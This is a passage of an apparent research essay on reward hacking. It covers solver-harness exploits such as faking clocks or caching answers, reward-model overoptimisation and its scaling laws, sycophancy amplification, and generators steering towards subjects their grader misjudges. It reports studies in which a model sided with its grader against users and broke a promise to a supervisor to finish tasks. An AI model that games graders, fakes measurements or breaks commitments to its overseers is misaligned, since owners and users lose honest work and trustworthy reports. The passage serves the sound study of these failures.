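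End-to-end timing can miss a slowdown in one part of a program. If a kernel accounts for 2% of the running time, a version that takes twice as long adds only 2% to the total, which is within the margin that Huang and colleagues allow for noise. End-to-end timing also doesn't stop generated code from reusing stored answers if the test repeats its inputs, or from faking a faster time if it can change the clock.

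Running the generated code in a separate process can protect the clock if the clock is outside that process. *SOL-ExecBench* runs each submission in its own process so that one submission cannot affect later ones, but the harness still has to check whether the submission has changed the timing functions. A program in a separate process can also still save results to disk for its next run.

Isolation can also make a harness reject honest kernels. Zhong and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of the 15 known exploits, and 62% of its attacks succeeded against the original harness. After eight rounds of patching, none did. But in round 11, the patched harness accepted only 22% of the honest kernels by Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 94% of Gemini's, and the final version rejected them all. One patch ran each trial in a new thread, which broke any kernel that had set up its own link to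 Nvidia's matrix library in an earlier thread, as Opus's kernels often did. Relaxing two of the patches raised the acceptance rates to 92% for Opus and 98% for Gemini without letting any of the attacks through.

The loop had tested its patches only against PyTorch's reference program, which never used the features that the patches broke. An owner who hardens a solver's harness should test it on several legitimate formulations written in different styles. Otherwise, the harness may steer the generator away from good formulations.

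Gao and colleagues also require that the measured time belong to the submitted code. A kernel gets credit for speed only if the harness can confirm that the kernel ran on the chip and produced the output. They restrict kernels that use several streams because their tools cannot yet observe all streams reliably. They leave precompiled code to human reviewers.

Solvers also let you count work instead of time. Gurobi's work units, from the example with random seeds, come out the same whenever the same problem runs with the same settings on the same computer. Neither a busy machine nor a change to the harness's clock affects them. But they cover only what the solver does, so the delivery company's 50 seconds of route calculation would still go uncounted. A unit is only roughly a second, and the rate varies between formulations, so fewer units do not guarantee a shorter wait.

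Work counts are therefore most useful alongside end-to-end times. If a new formulation halves the measured time but the solver does the same amount of work, the owner should suspect the clock or the computer. If the work falls sharply but the end-to-end time hardly changes, the computation has probably moved outside the solver.

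## Why the distinction may collapse for learned graders

These checks work because the harness can test a solver's answer and its running time separately. A learned grader gives only one number. When that number rises, the owner can't tell from it whether the output has improved or just suits the grader better.

### One number instead of two

A generator that switches from MTZ to DFJ earns a legitimate gain without improving the answer, because the owner wants the time saved. A grade has no separate cost in it. It consists of what the output is worth to the owner, plus whatever else the grader added or subtracted:

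```
grade  =  true value  +  error
```

A change to an output can raise its grade by raising the true value, which is better work, or by raising only the error, which exploits the grader. Graders take time to read an output, but owners rarely reward a generator for making grading quicker. No part of the grade therefore corresponds to the solver's running time, so a gain like the one from switching to DFJ isn't possible.

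The argument assumes that the owner has no use for an output that is only easier to grade, which is doubtful for proofs and other checkable answers. It also assumes that an output such as a reply to a customer has a true value apart from anyone's grade, which is harder to defend.

### What an output graded 2 is worth

Even a grader with no particular weakness will overrate the outputs it ranks highest. Suppose that across a generator's outputs, true value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For this case, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the expected true value of an output with a known grade:

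```
expected true value  =  grade × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)
                     =  2 × 1 / (1 + 1)
                     =  1
```

Half of the grade is error, even though nobody tried to fool the grader. If the error had three times the variance of the true value, an output graded 2 would be worth only 0.5 on average.

The same thing happened with the ten constraint orderings. If the harness keeps the output with the highest grade out of ten, that grade averages 2.18, but the output's true value averages only 1.09. A perfect grader would have picked an output worth 1.54 on average. Rerunning with new random seeds showed which ordering had been lucky, but grading the same output again will usually repeat the same error. A second grader with independent errors would help, because it would give an average grade of 1 to outputs that the first grader gave a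 2. This is the substitution test, but two graders trained on the same data may well share their errors.

Whether this selection counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Half of the gain is error, so on the proposed distinction half of it is exploitation. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the selection would not count as hacking, because the selected output is still worth more than an average one. In this simple model a higher grade always means a higher expected true value, so the owner never has a reason to stop selecting.

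### When rare errors dominate

That reassurance depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the true value is normal as before, but the chance that the error exceeds x falls as 1/x³. The expected true value of the outputs that the harness keeps is then:

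| Outputs kept | With normal error | With heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Graded above 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Graded above 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed error, nearly every grade above 100 is due to one huge error, so these grades are almost useless for judging quality, and stricter selection makes the result worse.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the error is independent of the true value and subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. They also assume that the true value has a finite mean and that its chance of exceeding t shrinks faster than the error's by more than a factor of t. Under these conditions, as the selection threshold rises, the expected true value of the selected outputs falls back to the average of all outputs. If the error's tail is light enough, as a normal distribution's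 is, and the true value has no upper limit, stricter selection instead raises the expected true value without limit.

Developers often try to contain errors by penalising KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved a model's outputs from those of the original model. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty cannot rule out the catastrophe. A model can produce outputs graded above t with probability c/t and otherwise behave as before. This raises its average grade by at least about c, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. A model that almost never misbehaves can therefore get an excellent average grade from a few extremely overrated outputs.

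The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem to have such errors. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, one of them gave grades that looked roughly normally distributed. A search for adversarial text raised the grade from an average of 0.33 to 2.24. But the language model was so unlikely to write that text that using it 1% of the time would add 13 units of divergence and raise the average grade by only about 0.02. Both graders were small, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and a stronger search might have found worse errors.

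Independence is a more doubtful assumption than light tails. Suppose a grader judges very good and very bad outputs perfectly, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on mediocre ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. The highest grades will go to mediocre outputs, because an error of 5 is far more common than a true value of 6. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value approaches 1 and goes no higher. (Kwa and colleagues, who devised this example, give the limit as 0, but the better mediocre outputs need smaller errors to pass the threshold, and this advantage grows as the threshold rises.) The errors average zero at every level of quality, so a test on typical outputs could make this grader look unbiased.

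### Measured over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true value changes as selection on a grade gets stronger. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of the labels to train proxy graders with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's responses against each proxy, either by picking the best of n responses or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

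The proxy's grade kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

```
best of n                gold score  =  d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning   gold score  =  d(α − β log d)
```

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Past the peak, the error grows faster than the grade, so each further gain in the grade lowers the true value the owner gets. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, this counts as hacking only once the curve falls below its starting level, past d = α/β.

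Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell more slowly. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than chance.

Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors a higher grade never lowers the expected quality of an output. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep giving higher grades to longer answers after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues suggest that outputs with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. Both explanations could be right, and in both the error depends on the kind of output.

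*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They asked how much true value the data could buy if the owner stopped at the best possible point:

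```
peak gain in gold score  =  a + b√(log M)          M = number of comparisons
```

In the theory, the limit on the gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Comparisons can identify good responses only among those that somebody compared, and the best of m normal draws improves only as the square root of log m. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by just 37%. The theory also implies that the divergence an owner allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

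The formula explained 99.2% of the variation among the smallest proxies, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find the peak. An owner without one has to guess when to stop and will usually gain less.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors speed up training. The owner still needs to know which errors a generator is collecting.

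### Generators that side with the grader

Selecting the best of n outputs can exploit a grader's errors only when one of the outputs happens to trigger them, while a generator that has learned what its grader rewards can target them. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 put the grader's preferences ahead of the user's. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Behaviour alone can't reveal this tendency when the grader and the user favour the same output, so the researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the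 automatic code grader favoured a compact way of building lists, while users favoured explicit loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies write code in the style they believe the grader favours, the model is siding with the grader.

Describing both preferences matters because in earlier trials, where the documents mentioned only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same. A change of style could therefore have been an attempt to please the user.

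Across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on some tests and mixed on others, including the most realistic programming exercises.

In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint's rates in the same two conditions were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it read the documents, so they did not create its tendency to break promises. Its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the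 grader would reward.

This tendency would do no harm with a perfect harness, because a generator that pursued only the score would produce right answers quickly. With a learned grader, the tendency makes any forecast based on typical errors less reliable. The grader in these documents was an automatic code grader, not necessarily a learned one, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. But a generator that follows its grader against the user's wishes is pursuing the grade even where it differs from the true value.

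### Raters' bias and the grader's departures from it

The gold-model experiments avoid the hardest premise, because the gold model's score is the true value by definition. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, they therefore miss any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. With human raters, the error has two parts:

```
error  =  (grade − raters' judgement)  +  (raters' judgement − true value)
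```

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how far graders depart from human raters. They used a language model to rewrite responses so that only one feature became stronger: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the graders disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, four reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The features correlated slightly negatively with human preference (−0.12) but positively with a strong reward model's grades (+0.36).

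Some of the difference may start as a small imbalance in the training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, raters had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, and a reward model can learn to apply such a weak preference consistently. Further training on pairs that penalised the exaggerated features lowered the average disagreement only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

A grader can also depart from its raters because of what it learned before it saw their judgements, since a reward model usually starts as a general language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models. When grading one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest grades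 to variants of "Love", and the one based on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The difference narrowed, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely disappear. In another pair, trained by a different method on more than 630,000 comparisons, a large difference remained.

Both graders learned from the same raters, so the raters cannot be the source of that difference. This suggests regrading the winning outputs with a grader built on a different language model. If a gain disappears, it probably came from a bias inherited from the first grader's language model. A gain that survives may still come from a bias that both graders learned from the raters.

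Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how such a bias grows. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Suppose raters choose an agreeing response over a correcting one 62% of the time, and that all agreeing responses are otherwise alike, as are all correcting ones. The usual method of training a reward model turns this preference into a difference in reward, and training the generator then multiplies the odds of agreement:

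```
reward difference   =  ln(0.62 / 0.38)  ≈  0.49
new odds            =  old odds × e^(0.49β)
```

Here β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. If the original model agreed with mistaken users half the time and β is 4, training raises the odds of agreement from 1 to about 7.1, so the model agrees with 88% of them. Training greatly amplifies the raters' mild preference for agreement, even though the grader reproduces their preferences exactly.

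Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, responses that endorsed the mistake earned a higher reward on average than those that corrected it. Picking the highest-reward response from several increased agreement with the user on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as their theory predicts. They attribute sycophancy to people's preferences rather than to a failure of reward modelling. That fits their theory, which assumes a perfect reward model, but the experiment tested reward models, not human raters.

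Other evidence on the raters is mixed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an analysis in which people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's views. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people chose the more flattering response only about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar rate. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, so they were clearly adding a bias of their own.

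### A flaw or a taste

Reward models gave the higher grade to list formatting in 89.5% of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15%. If a company wants its chat service to give replies that users like, and the raters resemble those users, then the raters' taste for lists is part of the true value, and a generator that learns to write lists is doing its job. A teacher who wants pupils to follow a connected argument could regard the same taste as an error, even though the output and the grade are the same.

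Agreement with a false statement leaves less room for choice. It harms any owner who wants accurate answers, however many raters approve, because the facts do not depend on the raters. "Love" and "Freedom" are at the other extreme. Raters could prefer one, and one grader may match that preference better, but there is no correct answer that raters and graders could both miss.

Just as the owner of a solver had to specify which running time matters and how large an error is acceptable, the owner of a learned grader has to specify whose judgement counts and under what conditions. One workable standard would be the judgement of specialists who have a day to check each claim. The owner can then send them a sample of the highest-graded outputs and see how much of the gain they confirm. If the owner instead accepts whatever grade this particular grader assigns, the error is zero by definition and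 no output could count as reward hacking, so the distinction collapses in that case too.

### Looking inside the grader

Developers can sometimes find the source of a solver's mistakes by inspecting it, as when they traced a wrong answer to a presolve rule and changed the rule. Inspecting a learned grader to separate the parts that recognise quality from the parts that make mistakes would avoid the need for specialists. But research on adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a neural network fail, gives reason to doubt that inspection would work as well for a learned grader.

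*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes networks' errors on slightly altered images to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right label very well but that people cannot make sense of and small changes can disrupt. A network trained on data in which only these patterns are informative can still classify ordinary images well. On this account, the same pattern produces correct answers on ordinary images and wrong ones on altered images, so removing the weakness would also reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

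Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. The hospital's identity is useful evidence where one hospital treats more pneumonia patients than another, but it is worthless at a new hospital. Someone who looked inside the classifier might find the part that detects the hospital, but they would still need to know where the owner means to use the classifier before calling that part a strength or an error. A grader's response to length poses the same problem if longer answers are better up to a point.

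Other researchers dispute how much this account explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that some non-robust features are entangled with meaningful patterns, while others are accidents of the dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates failures that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that adversarial examples may arise mainly because a network packs many features into the same neurons, where the features interfere with one another. Their evidence comes from toy models and one image classifier.

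The dispute matters to the owner of a grader because these kinds of error call for different tests. A blind spot in one set of weights is a plain flaw that a separately trained grader would probably not share. Interference between features might be visible in the grader's internals, and developers could try to reduce it without removing the features. A pattern that predicts quality in the training data is harder to deal with, because other graders trained on that data are likely to learn it too. It becomes an error only when the generator produces outputs where the pattern no longer predicts quality, and detecting this requires judging the outputs without relying on the grader.

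## Properties of a reward model other than accuracy

Two reward models that rank outputs equally well can differ greatly in how fast they train a generator. If this difference is like a difference in solvers' running times, a learned grader might have a property that a generator can legitimately exploit.

### The spacing of the grades

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, separate two properties:

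```
accuracy         =  share of pairs of outputs that the reward model ranks correctly
reward variance  =  average of (grade − average grade)²
```

The averages in the second line cover the outputs the generator is likely to write for a given prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the grades, while variance depends on the distances between them.

Suppose a prompt has a good, a fair and a poor answer, and two reward models both rank them correctly. One spaces its grades evenly and the other does not:

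| Reward model | Grades (good, fair, poor) | Variance for a generator that writes good and fair answers | Variance for a generator that writes fair and poor answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1, 0, −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uneven | 1, 0.9, −1 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Each generator writes its two usual answers equally often and almost never writes the third. Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average grades more likely, in proportion to how far above average they are. For the first generator, the uneven model's grades differ by only 0.1, so training takes ten times as long to reach any given share of good answers. For the second generator, training with the uneven model takes only about half as long to replace poor answers with fair ones.

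Razin and colleagues prove a general limit on the speed of training:

```
training time  ≥  C / (average reward variance)^(1/3)
```

This is the time it takes for the average of any chosen reward, including the true one, to rise by a given amount. C depends on that amount, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum length of the outputs and how sensitive the generator is to its weights. When variance is low, the training objective is nearly flat, so each step is small. The proof also shows that the steps do not soon become large. In the example, the uneven model's variance for the first generator is 100 times lower, which raises the lower limit on the time by a factor of 4.6, while the actual time rises by a factor of ten. C shrinks with the square of the output length, so for long texts the formula is more useful for showing that low variance slows training than for estimating the number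 of steps.

A second theorem shows that, for any starting generator, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The accurate model gives nearly the same grade to everything the generator is likely to write. The inaccurate model grades a single very good output far above the rest and ranks all the others in reverse. With 1,000 possible outputs, it ranks only 0.2% of pairs correctly, but training still moves towards the good output, at a speed that depends on how often the generator writes it at the start. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models make training fast and others make it slow, so the theorem does not imply that accuracy is harmful.

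Both theorems assume exact gradients and very small training steps, and the second also assumes that each output has its own adjustable parameter, which is not true of a language model. Neither theorem applies to a loop that keeps the best of several outputs. In such a loop, a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best output, however close the grades are.

### Training with a perfect but slow teacher

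To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from the preference dataset UltraFeedback. A stronger reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the generator's own outputs and other outputs, and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's grades closer together without changing their order. All the grades were on a common scale. Four of the graders, including ArmoRM itself, illustrate the range:

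| Grader | Variance | Accuracy on the generator's outputs | Accuracy on other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the generator's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated with variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the generator's outputs at −0.28. Training on the squeezed version of ArmoRM raised true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model could raise ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

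These correlations come from six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues deliberately made both accurate and slow. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the generator's outputs rise together, so they cannot show which one matters. The early advantage over ArmoRM is better evidence, because ArmoRM is perfectly accurate by definition and its grades had not been compressed.

High variance in a reward model's grades does not help if the grades are wrong. In a further test with four public reward models and several generators, one reward model's grades had the highest variance for every generator. Training with it raised its own grades the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward. The reward model that produced the largest gain depended on the generator.

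*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also found that the generator matters. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with success at picking the best of 16 answers. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, models with middling and high accuracy gave similar results, but performance dropped sharply if the reward model and the generator came from different lines of models. Low variance is one possible reason for the drop, though the experiment did not isolate it.

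Multiplying every grade by ten multiplies the variance by 100, but it also amplifies the noise in the gradient, which real training estimates from a sample of outputs. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling did not change the trends. Some training methods, such as the one Lu and colleagues used for *PEARL*, divide each reward by the spread of rewards within a group of attempts. In the example with good and fair answers, this would remove the tenfold difference, so the importance of variance also depends on the training method.

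### Whether variance is a performance profile

Reward variance resembles running time in that it can differ between two graders that never rank a pair wrongly, and it affects how much computing time training needs. But a generator cannot exploit it as it can exploit running time, by writing a faster formulation. A single answer has no variance, and its grade does not rise if the generator's other answers become more varied. Low variance slows the generator's progress towards higher grades but does not train it towards anything else.

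Only the people who design the training can use reward variance. For example, *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes adjusting the rewards for each prompt so that they vary more over the starting generator's outputs. Reward variance is therefore not a performance profile in the sense that applies to solvers.

One can also argue the opposite by treating the whole training process as the solver. Its input is a reward model, a starting generator and a set of prompts, its answer is a trained generator, and its running time depends heavily on the input. A program that chose the prompts and was scored on improvement per hour of training would have a performance profile to learn. It could pick prompts on which the reward model clearly separates the likely answers, which would be as legitimate as switching from MTZ to DFJ. If it were scored on the variance of the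 grades instead, it could cheat by picking prompts on which the grades are mostly noise.

This reading is coherent, and such a program could be useful. However, the program exploits the training process's profile, and it is not the generator whose outputs are graded, so nothing changes for that generator.

### Errors that speed up learning

Shang and colleagues start from the errors themselves and classify them as harmful, benign or beneficial according to their effect on training. Their analysis follows each output's logit, the number from which the generator calculates that output's probability. In the simplest case, where training on one output does not affect the logits of others:

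```
growth of logit  =  probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)
```

A common output with a decent reward can therefore grow much faster than a rare output with an excellent one. Suppose a generator nearly always writes a mediocre answer. The table compares training on the true rewards with training on a reward that wrongly marks the mediocre answer down to −1:

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Growth of logit | Altered reward | Growth of logit |
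|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.1% | 1 | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.0020 |
| Mediocre | 94.9% | 0.8 | 0.0852 | −1 | −0.0019 |
| Poor | 5.0% | −1 | −0.0855 | −1 | −0.0001 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer's logit grows almost 300 times as fast as the best one's, so the best answer becomes even rarer. Once nearly every answer is mediocre, the rewards hardly differ and training stalls. With the altered reward, only the best answer is above average, and its probability rises from the start. The error is beneficial because it keeps the generator from getting stuck producing mediocre answers.

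Higher variance cannot explain this benefit. At the start, the variance is about 0.15 with the true rewards and 0.004 with the altered ones, yet the altered ones lead to the best answer sooner. Shang and colleagues note the same reversal in their theorem. The true reward's variance collapses later, once the generator produces mostly the mediocre answer.

The theorem states that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough, but its conditions are extreme. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, they require the generator to write the mediocre answer at least 92% of the time and the best one less than about once in a million. The result can also reverse if the two answers are similar, as a nearly complete proof and a complete one might be. Learning to write one then helps the generator write the other, and lowering the reward for the nearly complete proof could keep it from ever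 finding the complete one.

Benign errors have little effect on training. For example, if an output's true reward is below average, it usually makes no difference how far below average the reward model places it. Errors on outputs that the generator almost never writes are also benign, although this guarantee weakens as training continues. The guarantee also assumes that rewards stay between −1 and 1, so it doesn't cover the rare but enormous overratings that Kwa and colleagues warned about.

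Harmful errors include overrating a poor output so much that training favours it over the best one. A smaller error can also be harmful, because training can stall when a poor but common output is graded as mediocre, just as it can when the output really is mediocre.

Shang and colleagues used these categories to improve the usual accuracy score. Their version ignores a ranking mistake if the grades of the worse outputs are all below the generator's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the scores with the gain in true reward, again treating ArmoRM's reward as the true one. The new score usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative, so knowing which errors are harmless is evidently not enough to predict how well a reward model will work in training.

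They also tested partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once (one example was to start the response with a verb). One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the instructions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit succeeded.

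The same could happen with the solver rewards. Chen and colleagues also gave credit for code that merely runs, so a model that often writes runnable code for the wrong problem might be slow to stop doing so.

A beneficial error is a wrong grade that causes the owner no loss, but it does not give the generator a performance profile to exploit. The mediocre answer gets a lower grade than it deserves, so the generator gains nothing from the error. As with variance, whoever designs the reward makes this choice. The owner of a solver could make a similar choice by giving no credit to formulations only slightly faster than the baseline.

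### Graders that are better at some subjects than others

A grader's reliability also varies by subject, as a solver's does. This variation is more promising as a profile because a generator may have some control over its subject. Malik and colleagues tested reward models on questions with one acceptable answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model with the highest overall score was right on 98.4% of the questions about staying on topic, 77.6% of those in maths, and 66.3% of those about precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, had different strengths, doing better in maths (89.8%) but worse on staying on topic (80.5%).

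The differences can be larger when a grader works outside the subject it was trained on. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports on a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution instead of just the result. The model was trained for maths and caught 45.5% of the errors in maths problems, but only 24.4% in physics, 13.2% in biology and 10.9% in logic. It still accepted 86.1% of the correct work in biology, so testing it only on correct solutions would not have revealed the problem.

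A reward model's score on questions with right answers is also a poor predictor of how well it judges matters of taste. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compared seven reward models whose scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%. On everyday questions that depend on the user's preferences, the same models scored between 60.0% and 68.7%. The best of 24 reward models in *RMGAP* (2026), which also tests for varied preferences, chose the preferred response in 70.0% of pairs.

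*Reward Auditor* (2025) examined how much reward models degrade when their inputs change superficially. The models were robust in maths and code but fragile in chat and safety. This is compatible with RewardBench 2, where the top model did much better on safety (96.7%) than on maths, because a reward model can usually be right about safety even if superficial changes easily alter its scores. Training a generator against such a model will push it towards whatever changes raise those scores.

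### Choosing where to be graded

Suppose a generator may write about either of two subjects. On both, the true value of its outputs is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The grader's errors are independent of quality and average zero, but their standard deviation is 0.5 on one subject and 2 on the other. The generator writes ten outputs on a subject and submits the one with the highest grade:

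| Subject | Average grade of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable grader | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| Unreliable grader | 3.44 | 0.69 |

A generator that optimizes for the grade will choose the second subject, which doubles its grade but halves the value of its work. It moves towards the subject that the grader handles badly, whereas with an accurate checker and clock it would move towards inputs that the solver handles well.

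An owner who knows the size of the errors can reverse this by replacing each grade with the expected true value. The formula from Gao and colleagues divides grades by 1.25 on the first subject and by 5 on the second, so the winners now score 1.38 and 0.69. The generator does better on the first subject, where the grader is more likely to identify its best work. If the owner accepts either subject, this is an intended gain, and it is the closest a learned grader comes to a performance profile.

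A grader's accuracy across subjects still differs from a solver's performance profile. A solver that always gives right answers is still faster on some formulations than on others, but if a grader made no errors on two subjects, the generator would have no reason to prefer one. The generator therefore learns where the grader makes errors, even when it uses that knowledge to avoid them. Many generators also can't choose the subject, since a customer who asks about biology needs an answer about biology.

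The correction also requires a good estimate of the grader's errors. A common method is to train several reward models, or several final layers on one shared model, and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten such layers on the same data and found that they disagreed substantially about the same responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that uncertainty estimates can identify the half of cases on which a reward model is most reliable, but that the performance of older methods varied between datasets.

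*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that none was best in every case. Larger reward models tended to be more overconfident. The comparison used fixed sets of responses, so it did not test what happens when a generator is trained against the estimates. If a generator gets more reward for confident grades, training can push it toward outputs on which the grader is confidently wrong.

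Errors on unfamiliar subjects may also be biased in one direction, and dividing the grades by a constant does not correct that bias. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studied process reward models that estimate how likely a partial solution is to succeed. Part of the error came from the reward model itself, and part from using one generator's success rate to judge another's work. In an experiment on the second source, the overestimates were larger on unfamiliar problems, where a generator would gain most from them.

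Some generators choose their own tasks. In self-play, one model proposes problems and another tries to solve them, and the proposer gets a higher reward for harder problems. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a version where the proposer writes a program and an input, the computer runs the program to get the right output, and a filter decides whether the problem enters the training set. Like Bossek and Wagner's search for hard instances, the proposer is meant to look for problems that the other model gets wrong.

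*Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that a proposer with this reward may instead write ill-posed or impossible problems, which look hard only because no answer can pass. It therefore rewards only problems that pass a quality filter. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses formal verification to check solutions, so a program cannot pass just by satisfying incomplete tests.

These systems can let a model choose its tasks because something other than a learned grader decides whether an answer is right.

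## Writing for a grader versus deceiving it

Learned graders also judge claims that someone can check independently. For example, a language model may grade written solutions to mathematics problems with known answers. If a generator's grades rise, the owner can then check whether it is getting them for correct solutions or incorrect ones.

Let q be the chance that the grader accepts a solution. Suppose a generator rewrites correct solutions in clearer steps, and q rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Out of 100 such solutions, the grader now wrongly rejects 10 instead of 40. If the generator polishes wrong solutions and q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the grader wrongly accepts 90 out of 100 instead of 10.

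Writing for a grader is like switching from MTZ to DFJ constraints, because the answer was already right and the new version better suits the program that processes it. Deceiving the grader is like getting a wrong formulation past a faulty check.

### The objection that both exploit mistakes

A perfect grader would accept every correct solution, however badly written, and reject every wrong one, so neither rewrite would gain anything. On this view, both generators exploit the grader's errors.

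The earlier formula seems to lead to the same conclusion. With speed left out, the correct solution has a true score of 1 before and after the rewrite, while its average error goes from −0.4 to −0.1, so the whole gain of 0.3 is a change in error. The substitution test does too, because a perfect grader accepts both versions and the clearer one loses its advantage.

But this true score leaves out what a wrong rejection costs. An owner who acts on the grader's verdict gets nothing from a correct solution that the grader rejects. Suppose an accepted correct solution is worth 1 and an accepted wrong one costs L:

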